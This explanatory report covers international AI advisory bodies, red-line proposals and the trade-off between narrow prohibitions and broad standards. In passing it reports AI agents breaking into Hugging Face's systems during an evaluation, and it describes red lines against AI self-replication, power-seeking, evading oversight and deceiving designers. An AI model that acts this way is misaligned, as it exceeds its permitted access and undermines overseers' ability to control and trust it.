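# International Advisory Bodies on AI Risk: Their Scope, Their Design and the Breadth of Their Standards

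## What international advisory bodies on AI risk do

An international advisory body on AI risk is a group appointed by governments or an international organisation to assess evidence about artificial intelligence (AI) or to recommend action on it. It cannot bind states or companies. The United Nations has set up two such bodies since 2023, and a third group of experts writes the International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned in 2023. Their subjects include the use of AI to make weapons, AI systems that people can no longer direct or stop, discrimination by automated decisions, and the position of countries that lack the computing power and trained staff to build their own AI.

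### Five kinds of output

A document about AI risk can inform, recommend, forbid, specify or compel, and each of these has its own name.

A *scientific assessment* reports what research shows and where researchers disagree, and leaves the decision to its readers. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) published one in September 2026. That summer, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was evaluating the agents. The UN Panel's announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), names three conditions for losing control of an AI system, all present in this case: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. The experts did not predict a severe loss of control, but they also declined to treat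 that uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. The UN calls this approach "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and it is hard to maintain. In the same announcement, one member, Qinghua Lu, gave advice, saying that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones".

*Policy advice* recommends a course of action. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, a temporary group of experts, recommended measures that included setting up a UN scientific panel.

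A *red line* is a use, behaviour or capability of AI that advocates of the line want prohibited regardless of its benefits. The *UN Secretary-General’s AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (2023) names machines selecting and harming human beings on their own as one. The Body was less sure how to apply red lines, and its questions for consultation included what should trigger one and how it would be enforced.

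A *standard* is a shared specification of what an organisation must do, measure or report. ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards organisations published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems. A company may ignore the standard unless a law or contract requires compliance.

A *binding rule* is a law or treaty with legal consequences for those who break it, such as the European Union's AI Act. Such rules are rare. The Hariri Foundation's *AI Reports Observatory* classifies six of its 103 documents on AI governance as binding: the AI Act and its 2026 amendment, a Council of Europe convention, and three national statutes.

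The same content can take several of these forms. A ban on machines that choose and kill human targets is policy advice when experts propose it and a binding rule once a treaty contains it, and it is a red line in both cases.

### Influence without legal force

With so few binding texts, advisory bodies need other ways to have influence. One is to publish assessments that give all governments the same evidence at the same time. Companies know far more about their models than most governments do, and most governments have not taken part in the main discussions. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI looked at seven international AI initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) had joined all of them, and 118 had joined none.

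Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, is cautiously hopeful that shared evidence can change what governments do. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he cites the expert panels on climate change and biodiversity as cases where science has helped to galvanise collective action. For the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to do the same, he argues, governments must find it responsive to them, and its scientists must stay free to report what governments would rather not hear. The climate panel is a mixed precedent, because its assessments take six to seven years and governments have found them harder to approve as the subject has grown more political. The AI panel reports every year, which leaves less time for review. Its *Preliminary Report* of July 2026 notes a difficulty that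 faster reporting does not remove, which is that policymakers need evidence but may lose the chance to act if they wait until it is conclusive.

Agreed vocabulary is a more modest contribution, and probably an underrated one. In 2024 the High-level Advisory Body found that standards organisations had no common language and no agreed definitions of "fairness", "safety" or "transparency". Experts at a London workshop that February had the same trouble with "incident". They asked whether near misses count, and whether a self-driving car crash is an AI incident, a transport incident or both, according to the Royal Society's *The United Nations’ role in international AI governance*. Without a common definition, countries can learn very little from each other's incident counts. In September 2026 Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN Panel, was still asking for one at a Security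 Council meeting, along with a shared way to report incidents, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

Advisory bodies also supply wording for laws, since officials seldom draft one from scratch. The EU's AI Act defines an AI system in very similar words to those of the OECD (the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, whose members are mostly wealthy democracies). The High-level Advisory Body cited the OECD's definition in a note to the opening words of its interim report. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, traces the wording into the UN Panel's first report. He argues that successive revisions have removed the people who design and train AI systems from the definition, and that policies based on the report will repeat the omission. Whether or not one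 accepts his reading, the wording of a non-binding text deserves this much scrutiny only because governments reuse it.

### The main bodies

The General Assembly appointed the UN Panel's 40 members in February 2026. The Panel writes an annual assessment of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts outside the military field, and according to the UN's *FAQ* it "will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy". It presents the assessment to governments, companies and civil society at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting. According to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, delegations from 163 countries attended the first session, in Geneva in July 2026. The next session will take place in New York in May 2027.

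The International AI Safety Report has a narrower subject, the safety of advanced AI systems. It began at the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* dates the interim version to May 2024 and the first full edition to January 2025. Bengio chairs it, so he has a senior role in both of the leading scientific assessments of AI risk.

The OECD adopted AI principles in 2019 and collects national AI policies in a public database. National AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models, and several formed an international network in 2024. In 2023, the High-level Advisory Body had suggested linking the institutes to reduce the risk of competing frameworks.

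The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write technical standards through their national member organisations. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, and the engineers' association IEEE also publish AI standards. Together, the four bodies had 3 AI standards in 2018 and 117 by June 2024.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) classifies this work by function, and its categories are still useful. It places the OECD, the G7 and ITU under building consensus on opportunities and risks, and ISO/IEC under setting safety norms and standards. It names no existing international body that helps countries apply standards or checks compliance. The UN Panel and the International AI Safety Report have since joined the consensus group, and the safety institutes have added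 testing. Neither the UN Panel nor the Global Dialogue has any power to check compliance.

Ho and colleagues also marked consensus-building in their map as doing nothing to harmonise regulation, which they expected only from setting standards and supporting their use. The use of the OECD's definition of an AI system in legislation suggests that this is too strong, since legislators who borrow the same words have already brought their laws a little closer together. But a definition is a small part of a law, and two countries that agree on what an AI system is can still require quite different tests of it.

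### The High-level Advisory Body and its two reports

The UN Secretary-General convened the High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023, three years after the idea appeared in his plan for digital cooperation. It had 38 members and a member secretary. They came from governments, companies, civil society and universities, and served in a personal capacity. Under their terms of reference, they were to serve for an initial year, write two reports and avoid duplicating existing forums.

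In the interim report of December 2023 they held back from proposing any particular institution. They listed seven functions instead, which one organisation or a network of them could perform:

1. Assess regularly where AI is heading and what it implies.
2. Make the governance efforts of different countries work together, under a framework with UN endorsement.
3. Develop and harmonise standards, safety frameworks and risk management frameworks.
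4. Help people to develop and use AI for economic and social benefit.
5. Promote collaboration on talent, computing power, data and open-source models.
6. Monitor risks, report incidents and coordinate the response to emergencies.
7. Hold developers and states to account on the basis of agreed norms.

The members expected that it would take 6 to 12 months to establish scientific assessment, 12 to 24 months for standard-setting and 36 months for verification and enforcement. But the General Assembly took 20 months to create a scientific panel, which presented a report a little over 10 months later.

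Participants at the London workshop objected that it was unclear who harmonised standards were for. Governments, an industry or local professional bodies might adopt them, and each would need a different text. The interim report had urged states to develop common standards without specifying who they were for.

The final report, published in September 2024, was more concrete. It proposed an international scientific panel, a policy dialogue twice a year, and an AI standards exchange that would keep a register of definitions and standards, debate their quality and identify gaps. The OECD's summary lists four further recommendations: a capacity development network, a global fund for AI, a global AI data framework, and an AI office in the UN Secretariat. The terms of reference had allowed for detailed plans for a new international agency, but the members preferred the AI office, which they called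 a "light, agile structure".

Member states adopted the proposals for a scientific panel and a global dialogue, with changes. They called for both in the Global Digital Compact, a September 2024 agreement on digital cooperation, and created them in August 2025 through General Assembly resolution 79/325. The Global Dialogue meets once a year instead of twice, and the UN Panel covers only non-military uses of AI. The clearest red line in the interim report that led to the panel, on machines that target people, therefore falls largely outside the panel's remit.

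The standards exchange exists in a reduced form. According to ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact*, IEC, ISO and ITU offered to build a database after the Compact endorsed the idea. ITU's *AI Standards Exchange Database* now gives access to more than 870 standards and related publications, some of them still in preparation. The database covers much of the exchange's role as a register. Debating the standards and finding the gaps requires meeting in person, and the three organisations hold a series of summits for this purpose. ANSI (2024), the American standards institute, described the summits as a direct response to the UN's call.

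There is less visible progress on the other proposals. The proposal for a fund led only to a UN report to the General Assembly on ways to finance AI training and capacity in poorer countries. The UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, whose remit is wider than AI, coordinates the Panel's secretariat with staff from ITU and UNESCO. This is similar to a task that the High-level Advisory Body intended for the AI office it proposed.

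### Two design questions

Whoever founds another such body, or gives an existing one new work, must decide how much it should cover. At the Security Council meeting of September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks. Their positions overlap, since Amodei also wanted systems for evaluating advanced models, but a body with 40 part-time experts and a yearly deadline cannot do all of this work at once.

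The first Global Dialogue gives some reason to doubt that a short list of prohibitions is easier to agree on than broader standards. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four points on which the co-chairs saw views converging: the promise of AI for development, the gaps in computing power and skills between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation. All four are broad, and none names a use of AI that states would forbid. The co-chairs also acknowledged that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", as quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The Center's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that universal membership gives the forum its legitimacy but also makes it hard to agree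 on more than the minimum every member will accept. The co-chairs of the 2027 session have to seek common understandings on priority areas in time for a review of the Global Digital Compact that September.

Advisory bodies also have to decide how their advice should fit with existing laws and guidance. In 2024, the High-level Advisory Body counted hundreds of guides, frameworks and principles on AI, and governments and companies have since written more. A new recommendation may repeat one of these texts, make it stricter, fill a gap between two of them or contradict a law in force, and its drafters need to know which before they publish.

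## Listing the red lines that others already endorse

A founder who wants a short list of prohibitions, such as the narrow agreements Amodei proposed to the Security Council, first has to find out which prohibitions already have support. That means collecting the main texts, recording who endorsed each one and whether it forbids anything, and comparing the texts on each candidate prohibition. Some of these texts prohibit nothing and the others prohibit different things, although campaigners often cite them together as signs of a growing consensus.

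### Step 1: collect the texts

Six texts make a reasonable starting set, since scientists, companies and states each endorsed at least one of them.

The most explicit prohibitions on dangerous AI capabilities come from scientists. In March 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between senior researchers from China, the United States and elsewhere, produced a statement in Beijing. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five red lines:

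1. An AI system must not be able to copy or improve itself unless humans explicitly approve and help. This includes creating new systems of similar or greater ability.
2. It must not act to gain undue power or influence.
3. It must not substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the treaties on biological and chemical weapons.
4. It must not be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or comparable harm.
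5. It must not be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it could or would cross the other four lines.

The fifth line protects the other four, because a system that could hide its abilities might pass any test for them. The scientists called the list incomplete and described how to enforce it. Governments would register models and training runs above certain thresholds. Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines. Countries would have access to global markets only if an international audit found their rules up to standard.

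Two months later, governments and companies met in South Korea for the AI Seoul Summit (2024). Ten countries and the EU issued a declaration, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a more detailed statement. Sixteen companies also accepted the voluntary commitments in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

Two of the texts are mainly about rights: UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI and Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which lists the practices that the EU bans outright. The set also includes the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a petition from September 2025, and the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration that governments and companies signed on 9 November 2026 at a meeting with the French president, Emmanuel Macron.

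Founders can add a text to the set if it forbids or warns of something specific and someone has endorsed it. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, mentions two texts that do not qualify. One is a Brazilian bill that would ban autonomous weapons but was not yet law when the article appeared. The other comes from a G7 process and calls on organisations not to develop AI systems that harm individuals, which is too vague to support any particular red line.

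### Step 2: record who endorsed each text and what it forbids

Only three of the six texts forbid anything. Of these, the IDAIS statement has no official force, and the UNESCO Recommendation does not bind member states, though all 193 adopted it. Article 5 of the EU AI Act is law throughout the EU.

The UNESCO Recommendation rejects mass surveillance and social scoring, the practice of rating people on their behaviour or personal characteristics and treating them better or worse as a result. Article 5 of the EU AI Act also bans social scoring. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* lists further EU bans on subliminal manipulation, exploiting people's vulnerabilities, indiscriminate biometric categorisation and certain kinds of real-time remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in live footage of a crowd.

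The Seoul texts name risks but set no thresholds for them. Ministers recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it gave meaningful help to non-state actors seeking chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or replicating without permission. They planned to identify thresholds for such risks and to develop proposals before the next summit, in France. The companies promised to set their own thresholds, and their commitments mention none of the eight candidates in the table below.

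The Paris Call is similar. Its signatories want a common framework for evaluating frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The framework would focus on loss of control and on misuse for cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The full text, in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), prohibits none of these.

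The signatories of the Global Call demand international red lines, but the statement they signed does not name any. The eight candidates appear only as examples in the campaign's answers to common questions, next to a note that the campaign "does not focus on endorsing any specific red lines". The signatures are therefore evidence of support for the idea of red lines, but not for a particular ban. Several of the examples also come from other texts in the set, so counting them as new support would count the same endorsements twice. The campaign credits UNESCO for the example on mass surveillance, and Chinese and American scientists for the one on self-replication.

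Lists of signatories need checking too. The Dutch government lists nine countries and nine companies as signatories of the Paris Call, while *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries and ten companies. Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom appear only in the Dutch list, and the company Sakana AI appears only in Stanciuc's.

Databases can also mislead about a document's status. AGORA, a collection of AI governance documents, lists the IDAIS statement as enacted, although the scientists had no power to enact anything. Sixteen companies had agreed to the Seoul commitments, but AGORA lists those as not yet enacted.

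### Step 3: compare the texts on each candidate

In the table, "forbids" means the text contains a prohibition, and "risk" means it names the danger without prohibiting anything. "Example" marks an illustration from the Global Call's answers, and a dash means the text has no relevant ban or warning. The UNESCO and EU columns rely mainly on the bans that *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* gives as examples, so they may understate the support in those two texts.

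| Candidate | IDAIS | AI Seoul Summit | UNESCO | EU Article 5 | Global Call | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons | Forbids | Risk (not nuclear) | – | – | Example | Risk |
| Severe cyberattacks | Forbids | – | – | – | Example | Risk |
| Autonomous replication or loss of control | Forbids | Risk | – | – | Example | Risk |
| Impersonating humans | – | – | – | – | Example | – |
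| Social scoring | – | – | Forbids | Forbids | Example | – |
| Mass surveillance | – | – | Forbids | Forbids in part | Example | – |
| AI command of nuclear weapons | – | – | – | – | Example | – |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | – | – | General principle | – | Example | – |

Several of these cells are judgement calls. The row on loss of control combines related but different ideas. The scientists forbade replication and self-improvement without human approval, the ministers in Seoul worried about models that evade oversight, and the Paris signatories referred to loss of control in general. A row on replication alone would leave out the Paris Call. Founders can always make agreement look wider by wording the candidate red lines more vaguely, but the disagreement will return when someone has to draft the rule.

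A red line against impersonation has less support than one might expect. The scientists' red line on deception protects designers and regulators but does not cover a chatbot that lets a customer believe it is human. The AI Act addresses such chatbots through a duty of disclosure that falls outside Article 5.

The UNESCO cell on autonomous weapons could be marked either way. According to the Recommendation, people should not, as a rule, cede life-and-death decisions to AI systems. That sentence does not mention weapons, and "as a rule" leaves room for exceptions, so the table does not count it as a ban. A founder who did count it would add autonomous weapons to the candidates that states have already rejected.

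### What survives the count

The next table applies five rules for inclusion to these results. "Mention" includes a ban, a warning or an example.

| Rule for inclusion | Candidates that survive |
|---|---|
| All six texts forbid it | None |
| At least four texts forbid it | None |
| At least one text backed by states forbids it | Social scoring; mass surveillance |
| The scientists' statement forbids it | Help with weapons; cyberattacks; replication or loss of control |
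| At least four texts mention it | Help with weapons; replication or loss of control |

The first two rules could not produce any results, because only three of the texts contain prohibitions. Social scoring comes closest to qualifying, with two prohibitions. Counting the Global Call's examples as prohibitions would raise that to three, which is still too few.

The list of endorsed red lines depends on what a founder counts as endorsement. If a single prohibition by states is enough, the list contains social scoring and mass surveillance. If the test is widespread mention, it contains weapons and loss of control. The two lists do not overlap. An advisory body could truthfully tell governments that UNESCO's members have rejected social scoring, or that ministers from 27 countries consider AI help with biological weapons a possible severe risk. It could not say that those ministers agreed to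 prohibit such help.

The Global Call campaign describes red lines as the "lowest common denominator on which states can agree". The table only weakly supports this claim, because states have put bans on social scoring and warnings about weapons into different documents, at different times and in different groups.

The scientists' list also shares no prohibition with the two rights-based texts, partly because they restrict different things. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* distinguishes between unacceptable uses of AI and unacceptable behaviours of AI systems. A ban on a use limits the people who deploy a system. For example, a police force may not run mass surveillance even if its software could. A ban on a behaviour limits the design, so that the system refuses to help anyone make a biological weapon. UNESCO and the EU mostly forbid uses, while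 IDAIS forbids behaviours and capabilities. The bans also apply to different groups, since thousands of public authorities and companies could misuse a scoring system, but only a few developers can build a frontier model.

The choice of candidates also affects the result. The eight leave out manipulation, which Article 5 bans in its subliminal form and which participants often raised at the Global Call's workshops. Manipulation might connect the two kinds of list better than any of the eight. But The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* reports that participants in a closed session in London in December 2025 disagreed about what should count as "material" manipulation and how to prove that an AI system had caused psychological harm. They proposed prohibiting systems with "superhuman persuasion" abilities, a different rule from a ban on subliminal techniques.

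The workshops also show how a search for common ground leaves out rights. The campaign reports that the same six subjects came up independently at every workshop: CBRN weapons, loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities, lethal autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. Neither social scoring nor mass surveillance is among them, although these are the only two candidates in the table that states have clearly prohibited. The London session, with 76 experts from 16 countries, did discuss a ban on using AI to monitor people for their political beliefs, but under the heading of human rights and justice, which is not one of the six. The campaign convened all the workshops, so their results were less independent than it suggests. The Future Society, one of the two organisations that manage the campaign, is more cautious about the London proposals, stating that they do not represent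 full consensus.

### Endorsements outside the six texts

The table's only support for a red line on AI command of nuclear weapons is an example from the Global Call. Yet in 2024, as the Global Call campaign points out, the leaders of the United States and China agreed that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. Neither country signed the Paris Call. Considering only texts about AI governance in general therefore misses a red line on which the two leading AI powers already agree.

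It also misses older law on weapons. Some of the London participants argued against negotiating a new treaty on AI and CBRN weapons because it might be weaker than the existing treaties. They preferred to base the red line on the Biological Weapons Convention, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and to have courts confirm that these apply to AI. The ministers in Seoul had also affirmed the biological and chemical weapons conventions, along with Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires states to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state actors.

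Such treaties make the red line on weapons much stronger than its single prohibition in the table suggests, but they do not specify what an AI developer must do. A ban on biological weapons, for example, does not determine how much help a model may give a biology student. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, began to address the chemical side of this question in March 2026 with a report on possible misuses of AI.

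A founder would do well to add a separate column for endorsements of this kind, because a promise by two leaders, a treaty on weapons and a statement on AI give different kinds of support.

### What a non-military remit removes

The UN Panel's remit is non-military, so it would have to drop lethal autonomous weapons and AI command of nuclear weapons from the list. The Future Society puts both under military escalation. Six candidates would remain. AI command of nuclear weapons is the only candidate on which the American and Chinese leaders have a specific agreement, so the Panel could not build on what may be the most useful precedent.

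The remit also affects how a body words the candidates that remain. The IDAIS statement's red line on weapons covers help to any actor, which would include a state's own weapons programme. The AI Seoul Summit text refers to non-state actors, which fits a civilian remit much better. A red line on cyberattacks has the same problem, since criminals and armed forces can use the same tools. The two rights-based prohibitions are easier to keep, because they mostly concern how governments and companies treat people in civilian life.

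A red line's absence from a body's list may reflect the body's remit more than its members' opinions. For example, the EU's AI Act does not apply to systems solely for military use, so the absence of autonomous weapons from the prohibitions in Article 5 does not imply approval of them.

### The Global Call's deadline

The Global Call is the most prominent attempt to turn scattered endorsements into an agreement. The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society launched it during the General Assembly in September 2025. The Global Call urges governments to agree on red lines and have them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026.

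More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed. The signatories include Bengio and his fellow computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, the former presidents Mary Robinson of Ireland and Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. They also include employees of companies that the red lines would restrict, such as Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer. These employees signed as individuals, while the Chinese developer Z.ai signed as an organisation. No government is among the signatories.

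The campaign's suggested route was more modest than its demand, since even complete success would have meant only the start of treaty talks by the deadline, with operational red lines still some way off. The campaign hoped that a group of willing countries would take up the idea, that the UN Panel would write a brief on clear and verifiable red lines, and that states would endorse a first set at a summit in India in February 2026. The Global Dialogue would then summarise a set of red lines in July. By the end of the year, a General Assembly resolution would invite negotiations, or a group of ministers would launch them.

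By early December 2026, governments had not endorsed red lines. The campaign's account of the year includes a workshop during the Indian summit but no endorsement by states, and the co-chairs of the Global Dialogue reported none either.

The broadest statement by national leaders, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), came on 21 September and has signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counts 21 countries, possibly because both the president and the prime minister of Finland signed. The leaders wanted common standards, shared reporting of serious incidents and mandatory testing before companies deploy their models. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model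 crosses a capability threshold. This threshold is the closest the leaders came to a red line, but they proposed no consequence for crossing it beyond convening states.

In the Paris Call, seven weeks later, developers went further on one point by committing to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training. This commitment partly overlaps with one of the Global Call's examples, a ban on systems that people cannot immediately terminate. But it does not ban any particular kind of system, and Stanciuc notes that the signatories set no shared risk limits. Ministers in Seoul had planned to have proposals on thresholds ready for a summit that took place in early 2025.

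The United States and China joined neither statement, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the Paris discussions. Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call either.

In late November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to establish safeguards within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). His deadline is almost eleven months after that of the Global Call.

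## Choosing between a short list of red lines and broader standards

The Global Call gave governments a deadline for a few prohibitions, while Guterres gave them one for a framework with common tests, transparency requirements, independent oversight and help for countries that cannot yet check AI systems for themselves. The founders of an advisory body face a similar choice when they set its scope. A narrow scope covers a few severe risks, or red lines that other bodies have already endorsed. A broad scope also covers matters such as testing, human rights, economic effects and access to AI.

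### Three scopes and a compromise

The hosts of the AI summits have faced this choice every year. The summits are a series of meetings between governments and companies that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Shortly before the Paris summit of February 2025, *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) set out three possible scopes for the series. All three kept "advanced AI" at the centre, meaning systems that match or exceed the most capable ones of the day.

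1. Safety alone. The summits would deal with the risks of advanced AI, as at Bletchley. Governments could concentrate their efforts, but some would feel that the meetings neglected the benefits.
2. Safety and benefits. The summits would also discuss what advanced AI could do for science and who would have access to it. The Seoul summit of 2024 went some way in this direction.
3. AI in general. The summits would add subjects that do not depend on the most capable systems, such as misinformation. The French hosts chose this scope for Paris, with tracks on the future of work and on innovation and culture. It can attract more countries, but it also involves many more companies and could draw the summits into disputes like those over social media.

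Velasco and colleagues recommended a compromise with two tracks. Track 1, on the governance of advanced AI, would include a core group of countries, perhaps 15 plus the EU, and the leading AI companies, possibly as observers. In Track 2, a wider set of countries would explore how AI can serve the public interest. Governments would concentrate their political declarations on Track 1.

The compromise protects the work on safety, but it gives most countries little influence over that work. The suggested members of Track 1 include no country from Africa or Latin America, not even Kenya, which belonged to the international network of AI safety institutes. Track 1 members would also choose the host of each summit. The paper concedes that focusing on advanced AI may divide the field artificially, but argues that such systems pose unique challenges.

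### The case for a short list

Supporters of a short list expect governments to agree on it sooner than on broader standards. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article first published on the Forbes website, argues that states almost always start governing a new technology with practical steps against particular risks, not a comprehensive regime, and then build on those steps. It gives civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance as examples.

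The EU's AI Act allows a fairly clean comparison because the same legislators passed red lines and broader duties in a single law. The red lines, which are the bans in Article 5, have applied since February 2025. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the EU has since deferred the duties for high-risk systems by 16 months. But the Act's transparency rules, which are also broader than a red line, took effect in August 2026. The delay affected the duties that needed the most technical detail, so the need for detail may delay a rule more than breadth does, and the drafters of a red line would need such detail too.

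A short list might also be easier for rival states to accept. The United States and China disagree about trade, chips and free speech, and a body that avoids these subjects gives them fewer reasons to stay away. But the gravest risks of AI overlap with military and intelligence work. A model that can find weaknesses in a power grid gives an advantage to the state that has it, even though it would be dangerous if criminals obtained it. Rivals may therefore find it easier to cooperate on medical AI than on cyberattacks, even though both fear cyberattacks more.

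The third argument is that a narrow body is less likely to repeat the work of others. When Velasco and colleagues wrote, the G7, the G20, the OECD and the UN were all working on AI, but none had a forum specifically for the most capable systems. The broad field has become more crowded since. Tanner and colleagues list a G7 summit with AI executives, the first Global Dialogue, two further UN forums in Geneva and China's World Artificial Intelligence Conference, all within about six weeks in the summer of 2026. But the narrow field is more crowded too. The International AI Safety Report, the safety institutes, the Finnish president's call and the Paris Call all deal with frontier models, so even a founder who chooses a narrow remit still has to find a specific gap.

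Finally, a short list makes failure easier to see. If governments promise that no AI system will help anyone build a biological weapon, a single case shows that the promise has failed, whereas governments that promise to promote trustworthy AI can always point to some progress. But this advantage depends on the wording, and short texts are often vague. If a prohibition lacks a definition or a test, it can fail without anyone being able to prove it.

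Velasco and colleagues cite the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as a treaty that succeeded partly because of its clearly defined scope. More precisely, its subject was narrow but its measures were varied. Developing countries had extra time to comply, and from 1990 a fund helped them pay for it. The GCSP article proposes a similar combination. It names only four risks: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that escape control. For these it proposes a threshold based on computing power, tests before release and prompt reporting of incidents.

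The founder of an advisory body has to choose both how many risks it will cover and how many measures it will recommend. Much of the disagreement between supporters of narrow and broad scope comes from treating these choices as one. For example, a body could cover only biological weapons and still recommend tests, reporting rules and money for laboratories in poorer countries.

### The case for broader standards

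Most governments have priorities that a list of catastrophic risks leaves out. The organisers of the first Global Dialogue received more than 1,500 written submissions before it began. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, meaning help with skills, computing power and institutions. Most other groups ranked safety first. A UN body that ignored capacity-building would neglect the top priority of the states that vote on its mandate and budget.

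But including a concern on the agenda is much easier than acting on it. In a July 2026 discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues, participants were cautiously positive about the Global Dialogue, but some found it abstract and saw no clear path forward. A broad agenda can lead to a final statement that covers every country's concerns without committing any country to action.

Broader standards would also cover harms that are already happening. The Elders, a group of former national leaders, warn about mass surveillance, discrimination and the electricity use of data centres alongside biological, chemical and nuclear risks. The first three affect many more people today than AI-designed weapons do. But Velasco and colleagues ask whether all such issues need coordinated action at summit level. A country can outlaw discrimination by its own banks without an international agreement, but it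 has far less control over a dangerous model developed by a company abroad.

Some present harms and severe risks have the same cause, which weakens the contrast between them. At the Delhi summit of February 2026, Abhishek Singh of India's AI Mission pointed out that developers assess most models mainly on English-language benchmarks, while India alone has 22 official languages, according to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network*. Poor testing in other languages means worse service for their speakers. It could also leave a severe risk undetected, such as a model that refuses to help with a weapon in English but helps in another language. A red line on weapons therefore needs testing in local languages, as inclusion does.

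Critics of short lists also worry that governments and companies will treat the minimum as all that is required. Once governments have agreed on a few prohibitions, companies can cite them when asked to do more, and legislators may feel that they have dealt with AI. No international list of red lines exists yet, so nobody can check whether this would happen. Drafters can reduce the risk by stating that any country may adopt stricter rules, as the Montreal Protocol does. Broad standards carry the same risk, because a company that meets a long and detailed standard has an even better excuse for doing nothing else.

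The remaining argument for broader standards is that they let governments trade concessions on one subject for gains on another. Extra subjects can help or hurt an agreement, depending on assumptions that are easier to see in a numerical example.

### Two illustrations with invented numbers

In the first illustration, ten states negotiate a text. Each state accepts any given clause with probability 0.95, independently of the other states and of its view of the other clauses. The text fails unless all ten states accept every clause.

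If ten states each accept any given clause with probability 0.95, independently of one another and of the other clauses, all ten will accept a single clause with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The probability falls to 0.95³⁰, or about 21%, for three clauses and to 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, for ten. The states will therefore almost never all accept a long text, even if each likes almost everything in it.

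The result changes a great deal under other assumptions:

| Assumption | Three clauses | Ten clauses |
|---|---|---|
| All ten states must accept every clause | 21% | 0.6% |
| Nine of the ten states are enough for each clause | 76% | 41% |
| Each state accepts either all the clauses or none | 60% | 60% |

The last row matters most for diplomacy. If a government decides by its general attitude to the agreement, or follows its allies, extra clauses don't make it less likely to agree. Real governments fall somewhere between this case and the first row, where each government judges each clause independently. All 193 members of UNESCO adopted its long Recommendation on AI, which would be practically impossible if they had judged it that way.

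The first row also assumes that states accept or reject the text as a whole. Suppose instead that the negotiators start with ten clauses and delete each one that any state rejects. On average about six survive, and at least three survive about 99% of the time. A founder who wants agreement on any three clauses would do better to propose ten and accept deletions than to propose three and insist on all of them. But the founder cannot choose which clauses survive, and the most demanding ones would probably be deleted first.

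Adding states has the same effect as adding clauses, because the exponent is the number of states multiplied by the number of clauses. Three states considering ten clauses have the same 21% chance as ten states considering three. This supports the idea behind Track 1, since a small group can consider a longer text with the same chance of agreement as a large group considering a shorter one.

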